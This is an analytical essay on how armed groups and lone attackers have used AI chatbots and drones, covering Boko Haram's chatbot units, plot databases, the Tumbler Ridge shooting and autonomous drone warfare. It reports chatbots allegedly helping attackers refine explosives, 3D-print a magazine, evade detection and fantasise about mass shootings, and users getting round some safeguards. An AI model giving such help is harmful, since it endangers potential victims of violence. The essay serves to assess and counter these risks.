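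Boguslaw (2026) reports in *AI Seeks Government-Sanctioned Spying on Dissenters* that AI industry groups have spent months lobbying to let AI companies and federal agencies share more information about US citizens. This could help protect staff who face real threats, but it could also lead to surveillance of peaceful critics. Veilleux-Lepage would rather reduce the grievances by holding particular people accountable for important AI decisions, requiring systems that outsiders can audit and giving those affected a way to appeal. He notes that violence over mechanisation seems to have declined after governments introduced regulation and welfare, but accepts that this does not prove they caused the decline.

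### When a few exceptions are enough

Even if most violent people are restrained, disorganised or content with guns, AI could still make mass killing much more likely. Amodei's argument about ability and motive depends only on there being a few people who want to kill without limit, so the aims of the typical terrorist group are almost irrelevant to it.

Suppose the world has 200 violent groups, four of which want to kill as many people as possible. If one group in 40 has the ability to do so, and ability has nothing to do with motive, the expected number of groups with both is 0.1. If AI raises the share with that ability to one in four, the expected number rises to one, even though the other 196 groups are as restrained as before.

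Byman and Subrahmanian largely concede the point. They see more danger in cults and nihilists than in groups with political aims, and they cite the FBI's recent category of "nihilistic violent extremists", people who hate society and want it to collapse. They conclude that even a small probability of catastrophe justifies "sustained vigilance". Broekaert and Clarke likewise think AI makes the worst cases more severe but adds only moderately to the severity of more likely ones. They class an AI-assisted mass-casualty attack as unlikely but foreseeable.

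The sceptics' best answer uses Amodei's own premise that motive and ability rarely go together. If that is true of groups as well as individuals, the four most dangerous groups in the example would be less likely than the others to gain the ability, and the expected number would stay below one. Aum Shinrikyo partly supports this answer, because it attracted talented people but used them badly.

AI could weaken that protection by reducing the need for colleagues. Motive would still matter, because halving the number of groups that want mass death would reduce the expected number of dangerous groups as much as halving the share of them that have the ability. But groups with that motive are hard to find in time, whereas a safeguard on a model can work even if no one knows in advance who wants to misuse it.

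## What armed groups and lone attackers have done with AI

Forecasts that terrorists will adopt AI slowly rely mostly on how they adopted drones, car bombs and social media. There is less direct evidence of how they use chatbots, because armed groups hide their methods and the police seldom publish a suspect's conversations. Most of that evidence comes from former members of one Nigerian group, researchers who collect public reports of plots, and the police and court records of a few lone attackers.

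### Boko Haram's AI units

The most detailed account of an armed group's use of AI is *God Has Helped Us, and So Will AI*, Juelich's study of Boko Haram, which the Cambridge Programme on AI Science & Policy published in July 2026. She held 57 face-to-face interviews with 27 former members in north-east Nigeria, according to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*. The former members came from both main factions, Islamic State West Africa Province (ISWAP), which is aligned with Islamic State, and its rival, JAS. Juelich dates the interviews to the summer of 2025 and early 2026, but she told AFP that the study covers 2023 and 2024, and that only one former member could describe the use of AI in 2025 (eNCA, *From bombmaking to motorcycle tweaks*).

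Both factions had units of specialists behind the front line who consulted chatbots. Each unit had five to 20 people, according to ASIS International's *Terrorist Groups Use AI as a Battle Consultant*. Ordinary fighters generally could not use the tools themselves. They passed questions to a commander or a member of the unit, who asked a chatbot and sent back the answer. The units also trained commanders and managed accounts and paid subscriptions on several platforms. Interviewees named ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek. Small Wars Journal's *Is AI Moving From Propaganda to Operations in Terrorist Organizations?* (2026) explains that leaders let only trusted, trained operators use the chatbots because they wanted to keep oversight.

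A unit like this can outlast its members, so it might limit the damage to a group when its experts die, as Islamic State's engineers did in Mosul. The arrangement is also vulnerable, because the units needed contacts outside Nigeria to help manage their subscriptions, and a company can close an account.

Much of the skill came from abroad. Former ISWAP members described repeated training sessions led by foreign jihadists between 2023 and 2025. One session brought together 30 to 50 leaders and selected fighters. An interviewee remembered the trainers using a projector to show how a chatbot worked. The trainers also handed out laptops, set up accounts and gave further help afterwards. Former JAS members said their faction received training too, through different contacts. Juelich thinks Islamic State has probably trained other affiliates, because it usually spreads technical skills across its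 network. That inference is plausible, but her interviewees could only describe Nigeria.

What terrorists publish may be a poor guide to when they adopt AI. Islamic State's Afghan branch did not publish its shallow advice on AI until June 2025. By then, according to the interviews, Islamic State trainers had spent about two years teaching commanders in Nigeria to use AI.

### Reported gains and failures

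Before operations, the factions asked chatbots for help with identifying captured weapons, fixing faulty ones, refining explosive devices and planning raids. During operations they sometimes asked how to adjust their tactics, and afterwards they used AI to review what had gone wrong. The interviewees' accounts are close to Brobst's hypothetical example of militants who capture a machine gun they can't operate.

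Interviewees said AI had helped the group make more powerful explosives, new types of device and bombs that were less dangerous to its own members. Some said AI had also helped them improve armed drones. One former fighter said the group had once lost 60 of the 200 fighters it sent into an attack, and had learned with AI's help that sending 20 sometimes made more sense.

Smaller units could raise the attempt rate as well as the success rate, because 200 fighters are enough for ten raids of 20 men each. But the interviewee may be crediting AI with a change that the group made because of its losses, since a commander who has just lost 60 men has a strong reason to change his tactics with or without a chatbot's advice.

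In the best-documented failure, ISWAP members asked AI how to jump motorcycles over the trenches that the army had dug around its bases. They had seen motorcycles jump over bridges in a film. According to The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning*, 18 fighters died in training and eight made the jump. A former member said that after repeated practice the group could jump in its next attack.

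"Trial and error can kill you. AI gives you accuracy," one former fighter told Juelich, according to the Washington Examiner's *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence* (2026). With the motorcycles, the fighters had the AI's advice but still had to learn by trial and error, which is a clear example of tacit knowledge. As a large group, ISWAP could lose 18 people while learning the skill and still go on to use it, whereas one such mistake would end a lone attacker's attempt.

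### How far to trust the interviews

Juelich had worked on Boko Haram for almost a decade, which helped her persuade people to talk. Graig Klein, who studies terrorism at Leiden University, said in France 24's *How jihadist groups like Boko Haram use AI for acts of terror* (2026) that the interviews supported what he had begun to find in his own research. Rebecca Hersman, a national security expert who has also studied the subject, told the Washington Examiner that terrorists mostly use AI for practical help, such as surveillance and choosing targets, and less for futuristic weapons.

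The interviews still rely on fallible memories. All 27 people had left the group, and some may have exaggerated its abilities, played down their own part or repeated what others had told them. Interviewing most of them more than once can expose inconsistencies, but the 57 interviews came from only 27 people, and several of them may have described the same training session.

Their accounts are more reliable on what the factions did than on how well it worked. Someone who attended a session with a foreign trainer and a projector is likely to remember it, but he is much less able to tell whether a bomb was stronger because of a chatbot, a better supply of materials or a more experienced builder.

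The study argues that improvements in the factions' abilities can reinforce one another. For example, better recruitment might bring in people with technical knowledge, who then make better use of AI in planning. According to ASIS International, the report says that combined improvements made possible complex operations, such as coordinated drone attacks on several sites, that no single improvement would have allowed. This account of how improvements combine may well be right, but the study does not measure how much AI improved the factions' abilities or say that AI enabled attacks that would otherwise have been impossible. It also leaves open whether the group could have got the same improvements from another source.

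Boko Haram had plenty of other sources of expertise. It was one of the world's most adaptable armed groups before it had chatbots, and the conflict has killed about 43,000 people. The foreigners who taught its commanders to use AI could have taught them about weapons directly, as jihadist trainers had done for years. The right baseline for measuring uplift is therefore an experienced insurgency with foreign advisers and an internet connection. Against that baseline, a chatbot may mainly add speed and convenience, since a commander can get an answer the same day instead of waiting for a specialist to cross a border.

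Juelich also did not test whether the methods her interviewees used against safeguards in 2023 and 2024 would work against the safeguards in place when she published. The International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT), a research institute in The Hague, later wrote that her work shows how easily terrorists can bypass "all guardrails". That is stronger than her own wording. In a passage that ADF Magazine quotes, she wrote that users had "successfully circumvented some safeguards", and her interviewees remembered chatbots refusing some requests.

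This evidence fits fairly well with Byman and Subrahmanian's expectation that AI will bring only modest gains in competence, but it contradicts the idea that armed groups adopt AI slowly. If the interviewees are right, both factions had built AI into their chain of command within about two years of ChatGPT's release. Their use of it remained conventional, although some interviewees said the group had considered mass-casualty weapons in the past.

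### Twelve plots, thirty cases and seventy deaths

Collections of public cases cover far more places than Juelich's interviews, but usually give less detail about each case. In October 2026, ICCT's *“Tell me how to make a bomb” Terrorist use of conversational AI* analysed twelve violent plots in which people had used AI chatbots. The researchers, Thomas Renard, Joana Cook and Uljana Vlagyimirova, chose plots in Europe and North America where AI had an operational role, and left out cases where people used it only for propaganda. They had identified at least eleven plots involving generative AI in those regions since the start of 2025.

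In late August 2026, police arrested a teenager in Montreal on suspicion of planning a school attack. They allege that the teenager used AI "in the potential planning of an attack", which could mean anything from asking a single question about a building to producing a detailed plan.

Broekaert and Webber (2025), in *AI Use in Terrorist Plots and Attacks Surges in 2025*, built a database of plots and attacks from that year and found three main uses of AI. People used it to learn about subjects such as explosives and avoiding detection, to produce images of the attack they had in mind, and to refine their tactics in conversation with it. The information and refined tactics could make an attack more effective. The images are unlikely to do so, though they might strengthen someone's wish to carry it out.

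Twelve plots can't show whether AI makes attacks more likely to succeed. The list includes only plots in which someone's use of a chatbot was discovered, and there is no list of similar plots without AI to compare them with. The number is also too small. Suppose, for illustration, that plots involving AI succeed a third of the time. A set of twelve would then contain between one and seven successes in about 97 per cent of cases. Twelve plots could easily look the same whether AI had doubled the success rate or left it unchanged.

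Tech Against Terrorism, a London non-profit that works with technology companies and governments, had recorded more than 30 public cases by July 2026 in which AI "acted as an operational assistant" (*AI TERRORISM BLIND SPOT*, 2026). It linked the cases, which involved at least 11 AI tools, to more than 70 deaths. It published these figures with a test of how chatbots respond to terrorists' requests. It also offers to help developers with such testing, so it benefits if people take the problem seriously.

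The two counts are compatible because Tech Against Terrorism's includes mass violence without a political motive and isn't limited to two continents. One of its cases is the explosion near the Red Fort in Delhi in November 2025. The organisation found that a cell aligned with al-Qaeda had used ChatGPT to research bomb-making beforehand, according to *AI models provide assistance to terror attacks* (McElroy, 2026).

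The cell also had to find materials, build a device, hide it and move it. Counting everyone who died in the explosion as "linked to" AI is accurate in the sense that the attackers used a chatbot. It doesn't mean that these people would be alive if the chatbot had not existed. To find the number of deaths that AI caused, one would have to subtract the deaths that would have happened without it. Four invented attacks illustrate the difference:

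| How the attacker used AI | Actual deaths | Deaths without AI | Deaths caused by AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| To write a statement about an attack he had already planned | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| To make a weapon more effective | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| For encouragement, without which he would not have attacked | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| For advice that turned out to be wrong | 2 | 6 | −4 |
| Total | 32 | 22 | 10 |

A tracker would link all 32 deaths to AI, although AI added only ten. In the last row, AI saved lives because the attacker followed its bad advice. Nobody knows the real figures for the third column, so AI may have caused almost none of the 70 deaths or most of them.

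A rising count of cases linked to AI would be hard to interpret. If the share of attackers who used a chatbot rose from 20 to 60 per cent over a few years because chatbots had become popular with everybody, the count would triple even if attacks were no more frequent or deadly. Chatbots also keep records, so investigators can find a conversation with ChatGPT more easily than a conversation with a friend or a page in a library book. AI may therefore look more important than influences that left no trace.

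Other biases make the count too low. DW's *Could AI help al-Qaeda and other groups plan terror attacks?* (2026) points out that security agencies often don't reveal how a suspect used AI. Someone who runs an open-weight model on his own computer and then deletes the conversations may leave nothing to find. The tracker is therefore useful as a minimum for how often violent people consult AI, but it doesn't measure how much harm AI does.

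### What lone attackers asked for

The details of individual cases are more informative because they show whether a chatbot helped plan the attack, encouraged the attacker or had little to do with the violence.

On 1 January 2025, Matthew Livelsberger, a US Army Green Beret, killed himself in a Tesla Cybertruck that exploded outside the Trump hotel in Las Vegas. Seven other people had minor injuries. The public evidence of his AI use is about planning. Police said he had asked ChatGPT about explosives, and OpenAI responded that the chatbot had given him publicly available information along with warnings. The Counter Extremism Project's *Artificial Intelligence and Extremism* describes the case as the first known criminal use of ChatGPT "of such magnitude" in the United States.

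Livelsberger's case is a poor example of AI turning a novice into a bomber, because he had special forces training and, if OpenAI's description is right, could have found the same information with a search engine. ChatGPT may have saved him some time. He left writings that explained his reasons, and the police described the chatbot as a source of information, not as the origin of his plan.

After his arrest in June 2025 for throwing an explosive device onto subway tracks, a suspect in New York said he had "used AI" to help make it, according to GNET, a research network on extremism and technology. Such a statement is weaker evidence than a chat log, because the suspect might be trying to share the blame or might not know which part of the AI's answer made any difference.

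In May 2025 a 16-year-old boy stabbed three girls at his school in Pirkkala, Finland. All three survived. GNET reports that he used ChatGPT to prepare for the attack and to draft a manifesto. A stabbing takes very little technical knowledge, so the preparation probably affected the girls' injuries less than his choice of victims did. In the manifesto he called girls "easier targets" and wrote that he liked the idea of hurting them. A second GNET article links these remarks to the misogyny of "incel" forums, which existed long before ChatGPT.

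This boy seems to have cared a great deal about his audience. *EU warns of a chilling new terror menace 25 years after 9/11* (Cook, 2026) reports that he allegedly shared his manifesto in WhatsApp groups, recorded the attack on Snapchat and asked for someone to keep the video for him until his release. He wrote that he wanted to do something "significant" and "exciting". If he attacked partly to gain attention, a tool that made the manifesto easier to write may have made the plan slightly more attractive to him, even though it seems to have had little effect on how badly people were hurt. The people he hoped to impress were probably a much stronger influence.

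The most troubling evidence comes from the shooting at Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old killed five students and a teacher at a high school and then herself, and about two dozen other people were injured, according to NPR's *How ChatGPT helped Canadian school shooter plan an attack and avoid detection* (2026). She had already killed two members of her family at home. OpenAI tried to keep her conversations with ChatGPT secret but lost in court (Global News, *OpenAI loses bid to keep Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT logs secret*, 2026). Filings that became public on 8 December quote the conversations.

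The amended lawsuit alleges that ChatGPT gave the shooter practical help with 3D-printing a high-capacity magazine, which holds extra ammunition (CBS News' *How ChatGPT helped fuel the Tumbler Ridge shooter's violent fantasies* (2026)). This help could have increased the number of victims only if she made a working magazine and used it in the attack.

According to the filings, ChatGPT also helped her avoid detection while she was plotting (ABC News' *ChatGPT helped school shooter avoid detection as she plotted mass killing* (2026)). Such advice could matter more than technical help, because discovery stopped far more of the plots in START's study than incompetence did. But the police in Tumbler Ridge already knew about her psychiatric history and the guns in her home, so it is hard to say what else they would have noticed if she had been less careful.

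The effect of encouragement is harder to judge. *‘Barbie with a body count’* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the shooter told ChatGPT about violent thoughts in the spring of 2025, most of a year before the attack. The lawsuit alleges that the chatbot later wrote violent stories and elaborate mass-shooting scenarios for her. According to NPR, the documents show that ChatGPT encouraged the attack and helped make it possible. Since she already had violent thoughts, ChatGPT is more likely to have strengthened them than created them. That could still have been decisive, because she might have lost interest in a few weeks without a chatbot that was always available and would continue the story.

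The lawyers for the victims' families chose which passages to quote, and a court has not yet decided whether OpenAI is liable. But the quotations come directly from the conversations rather than from anyone's memory of them, so they are better evidence than is available in most cases. They also make the chatbot's role harder to dismiss as incidental in Tumbler Ridge than in any other case.

According to DW, the man suspected of starting the 2025 Pacific Palisades fire in California had ChatGPT produce pictures of cities in flames and asked it who would be legally liable if a dropped cigarette started a fire. The pictures may be evidence of his state of mind, and the question may help prosecutors, but neither would have helped anyone light a fire. A tracker of deaths "linked to" AI that included the fire would still count all 12 people it killed, more than it would count for Tumbler Ridge.

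### Who gained more

Boko Haram's factions reported that AI mainly made their attacks more likely to succeed and more severe, with better coordination and stronger bombs. A large group can turn advice into results because it already has weapons, materials and people who can practise. It can also act on bad advice, learn that it is wrong and keep operating, as ISWAP did with its motorcycles.

Lone attackers had less use for technical advice. The Finnish attacker used a knife and the Canadian one used guns, which are both deadly without expert help. The Las Vegas attacker did want technical help, but he killed only himself despite his unusual training. These cases fit START's finding that shootings often succeed without much skill. They give little reason to think chatbots have so far made lone attackers much deadlier, though the printed magazine at Tumbler Ridge could turn out to be an exception.

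A lone attacker may gain more from having someone to talk to. Islamic State once used "virtual planners", members in conflict zones who contacted sympathisers online and coached them through attacks. Rueben Dass, a terrorism researcher in Singapore, told DW that AI has not replaced these planners but that some lone attackers now turn to ChatGPT for the same support. Adam Hadley, who directs Tech Against Terrorism, compares finding a bomb-making manual with having a "bomb-making coach". A coach can help an attacker continue when he is confused or losing heart, which could lead to more attempts and a higher success rate.

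Emily Klein of Moonshot, an organisation that counters online threats, thinks AI can shorten the path to violence by confirming people's grievances, but she sees no clear evidence that it is causing more people to become terrorists. Dass expects many more attacks to involve AI in some way, but he doubts that the total number of attacks will rise much or that AI alone will make attacks succeed.

European figures so far are consistent with his view. The number of completed, failed and foiled terrorist attacks in the European Union fell from 58 in 2024 to 45 in 2025, according to ASIS International and Europol's *EU TE SAT 2026* (2026), the EU police agency's annual terrorism report. Attackers completed 34 of the 58 attacks in 2024, or 59 per cent, and about half of those in 2025. Six people died in 2025. Most of the attacks and plots involved lone actors or small cells, the people one would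 expect to benefit from a chatbot's advice. Broekaert and Webber saw a notable rise in the use of AI to plan attacks in 2025.

The security services see little change. For *In Their Eyes*, Lecerf, Vlagyimirova and colleagues (2026) read 41 official reports from 23 EU countries and concluded that the threat was "persistent rather than fundamentally transformed". But most of those reports came out in 2025, so they largely describe the period before the cases that Broekaert and Webber collected. A fall of 13 attacks in one year could also have many causes and could hide a small increase due to AI.

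How much a gain from AI matters depends on how much violence an actor already commits, so making an active insurgency slightly deadlier can add as many deaths as a very large increase in lone attacks. The conflict with Boko Haram has killed an average of about 2,500 people a year since the insurgency began in 2009. If AI made it only 2 per cent deadlier, about 50 more people would die each year, as many as died in all 39 attacks that ISD counted in the United States in 2025. The average includes people killed by every side, so it overstates how many Boko Haram kills, but the comparison would hold even if the group were responsible for only part of it.

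An individual may still gain more from AI than an armed group does, relative to where he started. Boko Haram could already ask commanders, foreign trainers and bomb-makers, while a teenager planning an attack often had nobody he could safely ask. If AI mainly leads more such teenagers to attack, official terrorism figures might not show it. About a third of terrorism suspects arrested in the EU in 2025 were under 18, but many violent young people have no clear ideology. Europol keeps no statistics on this "nihilistic" violence, because countries define it differently and often treat it as ordinary crime.

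## Whether precise and autonomous weapons are reaching small groups

The armed groups and lone attackers known to have used AI mostly asked it for advice and then carried out the violence themselves. Fishman expects weapons that carry out more of the attack, probably drones that can find a target without a pilot. Insurgents and cartels already fly armed drones, but that is poor evidence about AI, because a drone can be cheap and accurate even when a person steers it the whole way.

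### Three degrees of autonomy

The pilot of a remote-controlled drone steers it by video feed until it hits something or drops its load. The pilot chooses the target, needs practice to hit it, and usually loses control if the enemy jams the signal.

With an AI-assisted drone, a person still chooses the target, but software takes over part of the flight. The software may steer the drone after a moving vehicle over the last stretch, or finish the attack after the drone loses contact with the pilot. This means the pilot needs less skill and jamming is less likely to stop the attack.

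People decide only where and when to launch a target-selecting weapon and what kinds of target it should attack. Software then searches the area and picks out a particular truck or person. Because no one has to steer these weapons, a single attacker could launch several at once. Landmines already kill people without anyone choosing the victim, but weapons that use AI can also move and, to some extent, tell one kind of target from another.

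Published figures on targeting speed often compare different parts of an operation. The Institute for Economics & Peace's *Global Peace Index 2026* reports that the time from finding a target to firing fell from about a day with cruise missiles to five seconds with a Russian drone that selects its own targets. But the day includes planning a whole mission, while the five seconds cover only the last step of a flight.

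### How far drones have spread

The Institute for Economics & Peace counts 364 recorded drone strikes in 2018 and more than 42,000 in 2025, using data from the conflict monitor ACLED. The count does not distinguish drones by how autonomous they are. The institute also reports that 565 "armed groups" carried out at least one drone attack between 2018 and 2025. The institute's website, Vision of Humanity, explains in *Terror groups are using Frontier AI to improve their tactical planning* that this category includes militaries, so the total counts an army that uses thousands of drones a day the same as a gang that used one drone once.

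The Russian-Ukrainian war accounts for most of the rise in strikes. In 2025, 57 per cent of strikes were in Ukraine, and about four in five of all strikes recorded since 2018 were part of the war. Ukraine's procurement agency supplied its forces with 2.4 million remotely piloted drones in a year, about 100 for every strike recorded in the country in 2025. Part of the gap is due to drones that fail or miss, but the strike count probably also combines many flights into single events and omits others.

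The number of deaths per strike also varied widely. Over the whole period, Ukraine had almost half of the strikes and 16.5 per cent of the deaths, while Palestine had 2.6 per cent of the strikes and 22 per cent of the deaths. On those figures, a recorded strike in Palestine was, on average, about 25 times as deadly as one in Ukraine.

Counts for particular armed groups are more useful here:

| Who carried out the attacks | Period | Recorded drone attacks |
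|---|---|---|
| Mexican cartels | 2020 | 5 |
| Mexican cartels | 2021 | 107 |
| Mexican cartels | 2022 | 233 |
| Mexican cartels | First half of 2023 | 260 |
| Armed groups in Colombia | 2024–2025 | 77 |
| JNIM, al-Qaeda's affiliate in the Sahel | 2023 to mid-November 2026 | 187 |
| Separatists in northern Mali | 2023 to mid-November 2026 | 48 |
| ISWAP | 2024 to mid-November 2026 | 15 |

The Mexican figures come from Kempkey and colleagues, and the Colombian ones from Colombia One's *Colombia Returns to Global Terrorism Index Top 10 As Violence Surges*. The African figures are ACLED data published in *African insurgents take war to the skies with off-the-shelf drones* (Corey-Boulet, Lewis and colleagues, Reuters, 2026).

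Counts of JNIM's armed drone attacks are hard to compare. In October 2025, *African Non-State Actors Put Drones on the Attack* (Dass, 2025) counted at least 17, and ACLED's total 13 months later was 11 times as high. JNIM stepped up its attacks in 2026, but part of the gap probably comes from different sources and definitions.

For some groups drones are still a minor weapon. ISWAP carried out 15 drone attacks in almost three years, compared with 92 attacks of all kinds in 2025 alone, according to Vision of Humanity. These groups use drones mainly to support ordinary assaults. *Drone Terror Rising* (Solano, 2026) reports that armed drones played a key role when ISWAP attacked Nigerian forces in four places at once in late October 2025. In September 2026 JNIM began an ambush in central Mali with drone strikes, and its fighters then attacked on the ground, according to *AES : comment les djihadistes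 ont appris à frapper avec des drones* (Noude, 2026).

The 77 attacks in Colombia killed ten people and injured more than 134. Drones can affect a war much more than these casualties suggest. Corey-Boulet and colleagues report that drones costing a few hundred dollars have ended the control of the air that governments in the Sahel once had with jets and helicopters. Those governments now have to protect aircraft, fuel depots and mines worth millions. This is close to Fishman's prediction of strategic effects without greater physical scale, except that AI had little to do with it.

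### How the capability travels

Kempkey and colleagues write of the movement of weapons and methods out of war zones that "what has transferred so far is human skill, not AI knowledge." The drones themselves are fairly easy to get. Experts told Reuters that West African groups buy commercial models, which smugglers bring into the desert for conversion. Dass writes that ISWAP and the Somali group al-Shabaab have also captured drones from government arsenals.

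Armed groups usually learn to use drones from people who already have the skill. A spokesman for the Azawad Liberation Front, the main separatist group in northern Mali, said that Ukrainians trained its members outside the country for 30 days in 2023. About ten months later, the group first used one-way attack drones, which fly into their targets, against Malian and Russian troops. Ukraine's foreign ministry denies supporting illegal armed groups. Islamic State sent 13 trainers from the Middle East to the Lake Chad region in late 2024, and its West African branch, ISWAP, carried out its first armed drone attack that December. The Houthis, an Iranian-backed movement in Yemen, have passed their expertise to al-Qaeda's branch there.

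A single defector may be enough to spread a method. Dass thinks an officer who left the separatists for JNIM in mid-2024 probably improved JNIM's drone operations, although Reuters could not establish whether JNIM had benefited from the Ukrainian training. JNIM was already using drones before he arrived. In September 2023 it dropped two explosive devices on a rival militia, but neither went off. JNIM's first attack failed and its drone use then grew rapidly, which fits the phases of adoption that Broekaert and Clarke described.

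Outside training seems to speed up groups that are already trying to use drones, but its importance is easy to overstate. Latin American cartel members reportedly joined Ukraine's foreign legion to learn to fly drones, but drone attacks in Mexico had multiplied before anyone reported this. Ukraine also reportedly sent about 150 drones and 20 experienced operators to Hayat Tahrir al-Sham, the group that led the overthrow of Syria's government in 2024. This aid played only a modest part, according to the same reporting, and the group had been making its own drones since 2019.

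All of these groups are large, and most hold territory where they can practise. ISS Africa's *Drones as weapons* names territory, outside support and technical know-how as the main influences on what drones a group acquires. A cell in a European city holds no territory and has to test its equipment where neighbours may notice. Returning fighters are the most likely link between these groups and such a cell. Kempkey and colleagues cite a study which found that at most one in nine Western jihadists who fought abroad came back to take part in a plot at home, but that plots involving returnees were more likely to cause deaths. Drone experience would make such a returnee more dangerous, though he would still need equipment and somewhere to prepare.

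Software could spread differently from piloting skills, because anyone can copy a file without meeting a trainer. *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* (Katola, 2026) reports that Ukrainian investigators found unencrypted, readable object-recognition software in the wreckage of a Russian drone. A militia that captured such a drone might get the software too, but it would still need someone able to adapt and test it, and a program that recognises Ukrainian army vehicles may be useless elsewhere. Kempkey and colleagues expect that AI could eventually spread by the same routes as piloting skills, and that attacks might then become more severe and more successful. They accept that this is an inference, since they have not yet seen it happen.

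### What armies have done in Ukraine

AI assistance is well established on both sides of the war in Ukraine. One Ukrainian drone, in service since 2023, can recognise 64 categories of Russian military equipment and complete a strike after losing contact with its operator. By 2025 some Ukrainian units were using software that lets one operator choose a target while a group of drones coordinates the attack. Kempkey and colleagues call this the first known routine use of swarm technology in combat, though a RUSI researcher said it fell short of what many would consider a full swarm.

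There is less evidence of weapons that select their own targets, but it is no longer negligible. The Institute for Economics & Peace says that Russia's V2U drone finds and selects targets with no link to an operator, and concludes that Russia has probably fielded a fully autonomous combat drone. Ukrainian intelligence estimated in mid-2025 that Russia was launching 30 to 50 V2Us a day. Ukraine's forces were receiving about 6,600 ordinary piloted drones a day around that time, so such weapons were a tiny part of the war.

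In the most closely examined case, on 6 July 2026, a small Russian drone crashed into a wall in Zaporizhzhia while apparently heading for a petrol station, and its debris killed three civilians. Ukrainian investigators who studied the wreckage say they can prove that AI chose the drone's final target, according to NTB's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026), which relays a New York Times report. If they are right, software selected the petrol station, but the civilians died because the drone missed it. The case is therefore stronger evidence that weapons that choose their own targets exist than that they are precise.

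Ukraine may already have used an autonomous weapon. Сизов (2026), in *Вперше росіян на полі бою знищів український ШІ безпілотник*, reports on a New Scientist interview with Oleksandr Kokhanovskyi, a Ukrainian drone developer. Kokhanovskyi described a trial near Bakhmut about two years earlier. The drones lost contact with their operators when they entered a set area, then found and attacked targets by themselves. People later found destroyed vehicles and dead Russian soldiers there. Nobody could watch the attacks without the link, so other weapons might have caused some of the damage. Ukraine has not adopted the system widely.

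The Institute for Economics & Peace describes an incident that casts some doubt on Kempkey and colleagues' conclusion that neither side has fielded a fully autonomous swarm. In May 2025, seven V2U drones reportedly left their planned mission, circled together and attacked a column of vehicles and civilians. If the drones made those decisions themselves, this was a small autonomous swarm. But observers on the ground could easily mistake a preprogrammed pattern for a decision by the drones.

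Most of this information comes from Ukrainian officials and companies, who have reasons to publicise Russian abuses and advertise their own industry. Physical wreckage is stronger evidence than interviews. McAuliffe (2026) writes in *Ukraine war speeding lethal race toward fully autonomous drones* that such weapons do not yet dominate the battlefield, but that hundreds or thousands of them could plausibly be operating at once within a few years.

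### No reported use by armed groups

None of Reuters, Dass, or Kempkey and colleagues reports that an armed group or a lone attacker has used a weapon that selects its own targets. Reuters describes an insurgent drone in Mali that "locks on" to a Russian vehicle, but this probably means only that the pilot took aim, since the same article explains that drones of this type are flown remotely by pilots. Former Boko Haram fighters said that chatbots had helped them improve armed drones, but using a chatbot for advice does not make a drone autonomous.

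An isolated use of an autonomous drone could have gone unrecognised, because a video of a drone hitting a truck looks much the same whether a pilot or a program steered it, and few governments in the Sahel can examine wreckage as thoroughly as Ukraine does. Routine use would be harder to miss, because groups such as JNIM film their attacks and publish the videos.

Insurgents also need autonomy less than Fishman's argument implies. Remote control already lets them attack from a distance without losing a fighter, and it works well against armies with little jamming equipment. They would have more reason to switch to autonomous weapons as those armies improve their defences. Autonomy would appeal to a lone attacker for a different reason, since software could make up for the practice and accomplices he lacks.

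### Whether a swarm could kill thousands

In a swarm, drones share information and divide the work, and the remaining drones take over from any that are lost. According to the Institute for Economics & Peace, armies have used swarms of several to several dozen drones. Demonstrations have involved hundreds, and some military plans assume thousands within the next decade.

Swarms could matter for mass killing because they save labour. Flying 1,000 piloted drones at once takes roughly 1,000 trained people, whom no small group has. Target-selecting drones would remove that limit. Large numbers also strain defences that armies designed to stop a few expensive missiles:

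Drones that get through = drones launched × (1 − share stopped)

A defence that stops 90 per cent of drones lets through 5 of 50, or 100 of 1,000. In the larger attack, more than 100 would probably get through, because the defender could run out of time or ammunition.

The main reason to doubt that drones let small groups commit mass-scale violence is that small drones carry little. An analyst whom Dass interviewed said that the weight drones can carry and the quality of the weapons still limit the damage in Africa. At the Colombian rate of one death for about eight attacks, killing 1,000 people would take 7,700 attacks. Attacks on crowds could be far deadlier than average. But even if every drone that reached its target killed one person, mass-scale violence would require thousands of drones to reach their targets.

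Supply and secrecy are also obstacles. A rich group could afford a thousand drones, which at a few hundred dollars each would cost less than a million dollars. Buying, storing and preparing them unnoticed would be much harder, and would require many of the helpers that autonomy was supposed to replace. Even JNIM, which has territory, smuggling routes and three years of experience, has averaged little more than one drone attack a week. Coordination is also difficult. The Ukrainian army has a large drone industry behind it, but an operator still chooses the target for its drone teams.

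The limit on payload would matter less if the drones carried chemical, biological or radiological agents instead of explosives. Kempkey and colleagues cite the researchers Zachary Kallenborn and Philipp Bleek, who worry about swarms used this way. Most of the killing power would then come from the agent, which the group would first have to obtain.

States face far lower barriers than small groups do. Ukraine may have been able to make up to five million drones in 2025. A state at war also has launch sites and trained crews, and it doesn't need to hide from its own police. If swarms become mass-scale weapons, armies will almost certainly have them first. A small group is more likely to use a handful of drones against something valuable or symbolic. Rebels in Ethiopia reportedly used drones in an attack on the capital, Addis Ababa, in October 2026.

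### Defences against drones

Jamming is the obvious defence against a remotely piloted drone, but it becomes less useful as drones become more autonomous. AI can guide a drone through the last part of an attack after the signal fails, and a weapon that selects its own targets needs no signal at all. Some of the Malian separatists' piloted drones already resist jamming. Defenders therefore need ways to stop the drone itself.

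Some defences against drones are simple. Nets over roads in eastern Ukraine have caught Russian drones, and a net works the same way whether a person or software is steering. The most impressive test result comes from a microwave weapon that the American company Epirus demonstrated at a military site in Indiana in August 2025. It defeated all 61 drones, 49 of them with a single pulse. This weakens the claim that large numbers must overwhelm any defence. But the crew knew that an attack was coming, and such a weapon protects only the area around it. Interceptors that shoot down drones one at a time often cost much more than the drones.

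African governments have fewer of these options. *Lessons from Africa's Drone Wars* (Allen, 2026) argues that cheap drones have given armed groups an advantage and that governments will need several layers of defence. Dass also recommends that countries tighten laws on buying and using drones, and share more intelligence to break up supply routes. This can work. In September 2024, security forces in the Somali region of Puntland arrested seven men for smuggling drones fitted with explosives. Stopping drones earlier is harder, because they are still ordinary products with many lawful buyers.

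Planning for drone attacks costs less than buying equipment to stop them. The Berlin Memorandum, a set of more than two dozen international recommendations on terrorists' use of drones, advises governments to include drones in their routine risk assessments and to learn from attacks elsewhere. That would help them decide which sites most need protection. Armies can put nets and jammers around a base, but they can't do the same for every market, school and place of worship, where even an inaccurate drone could hit someone.

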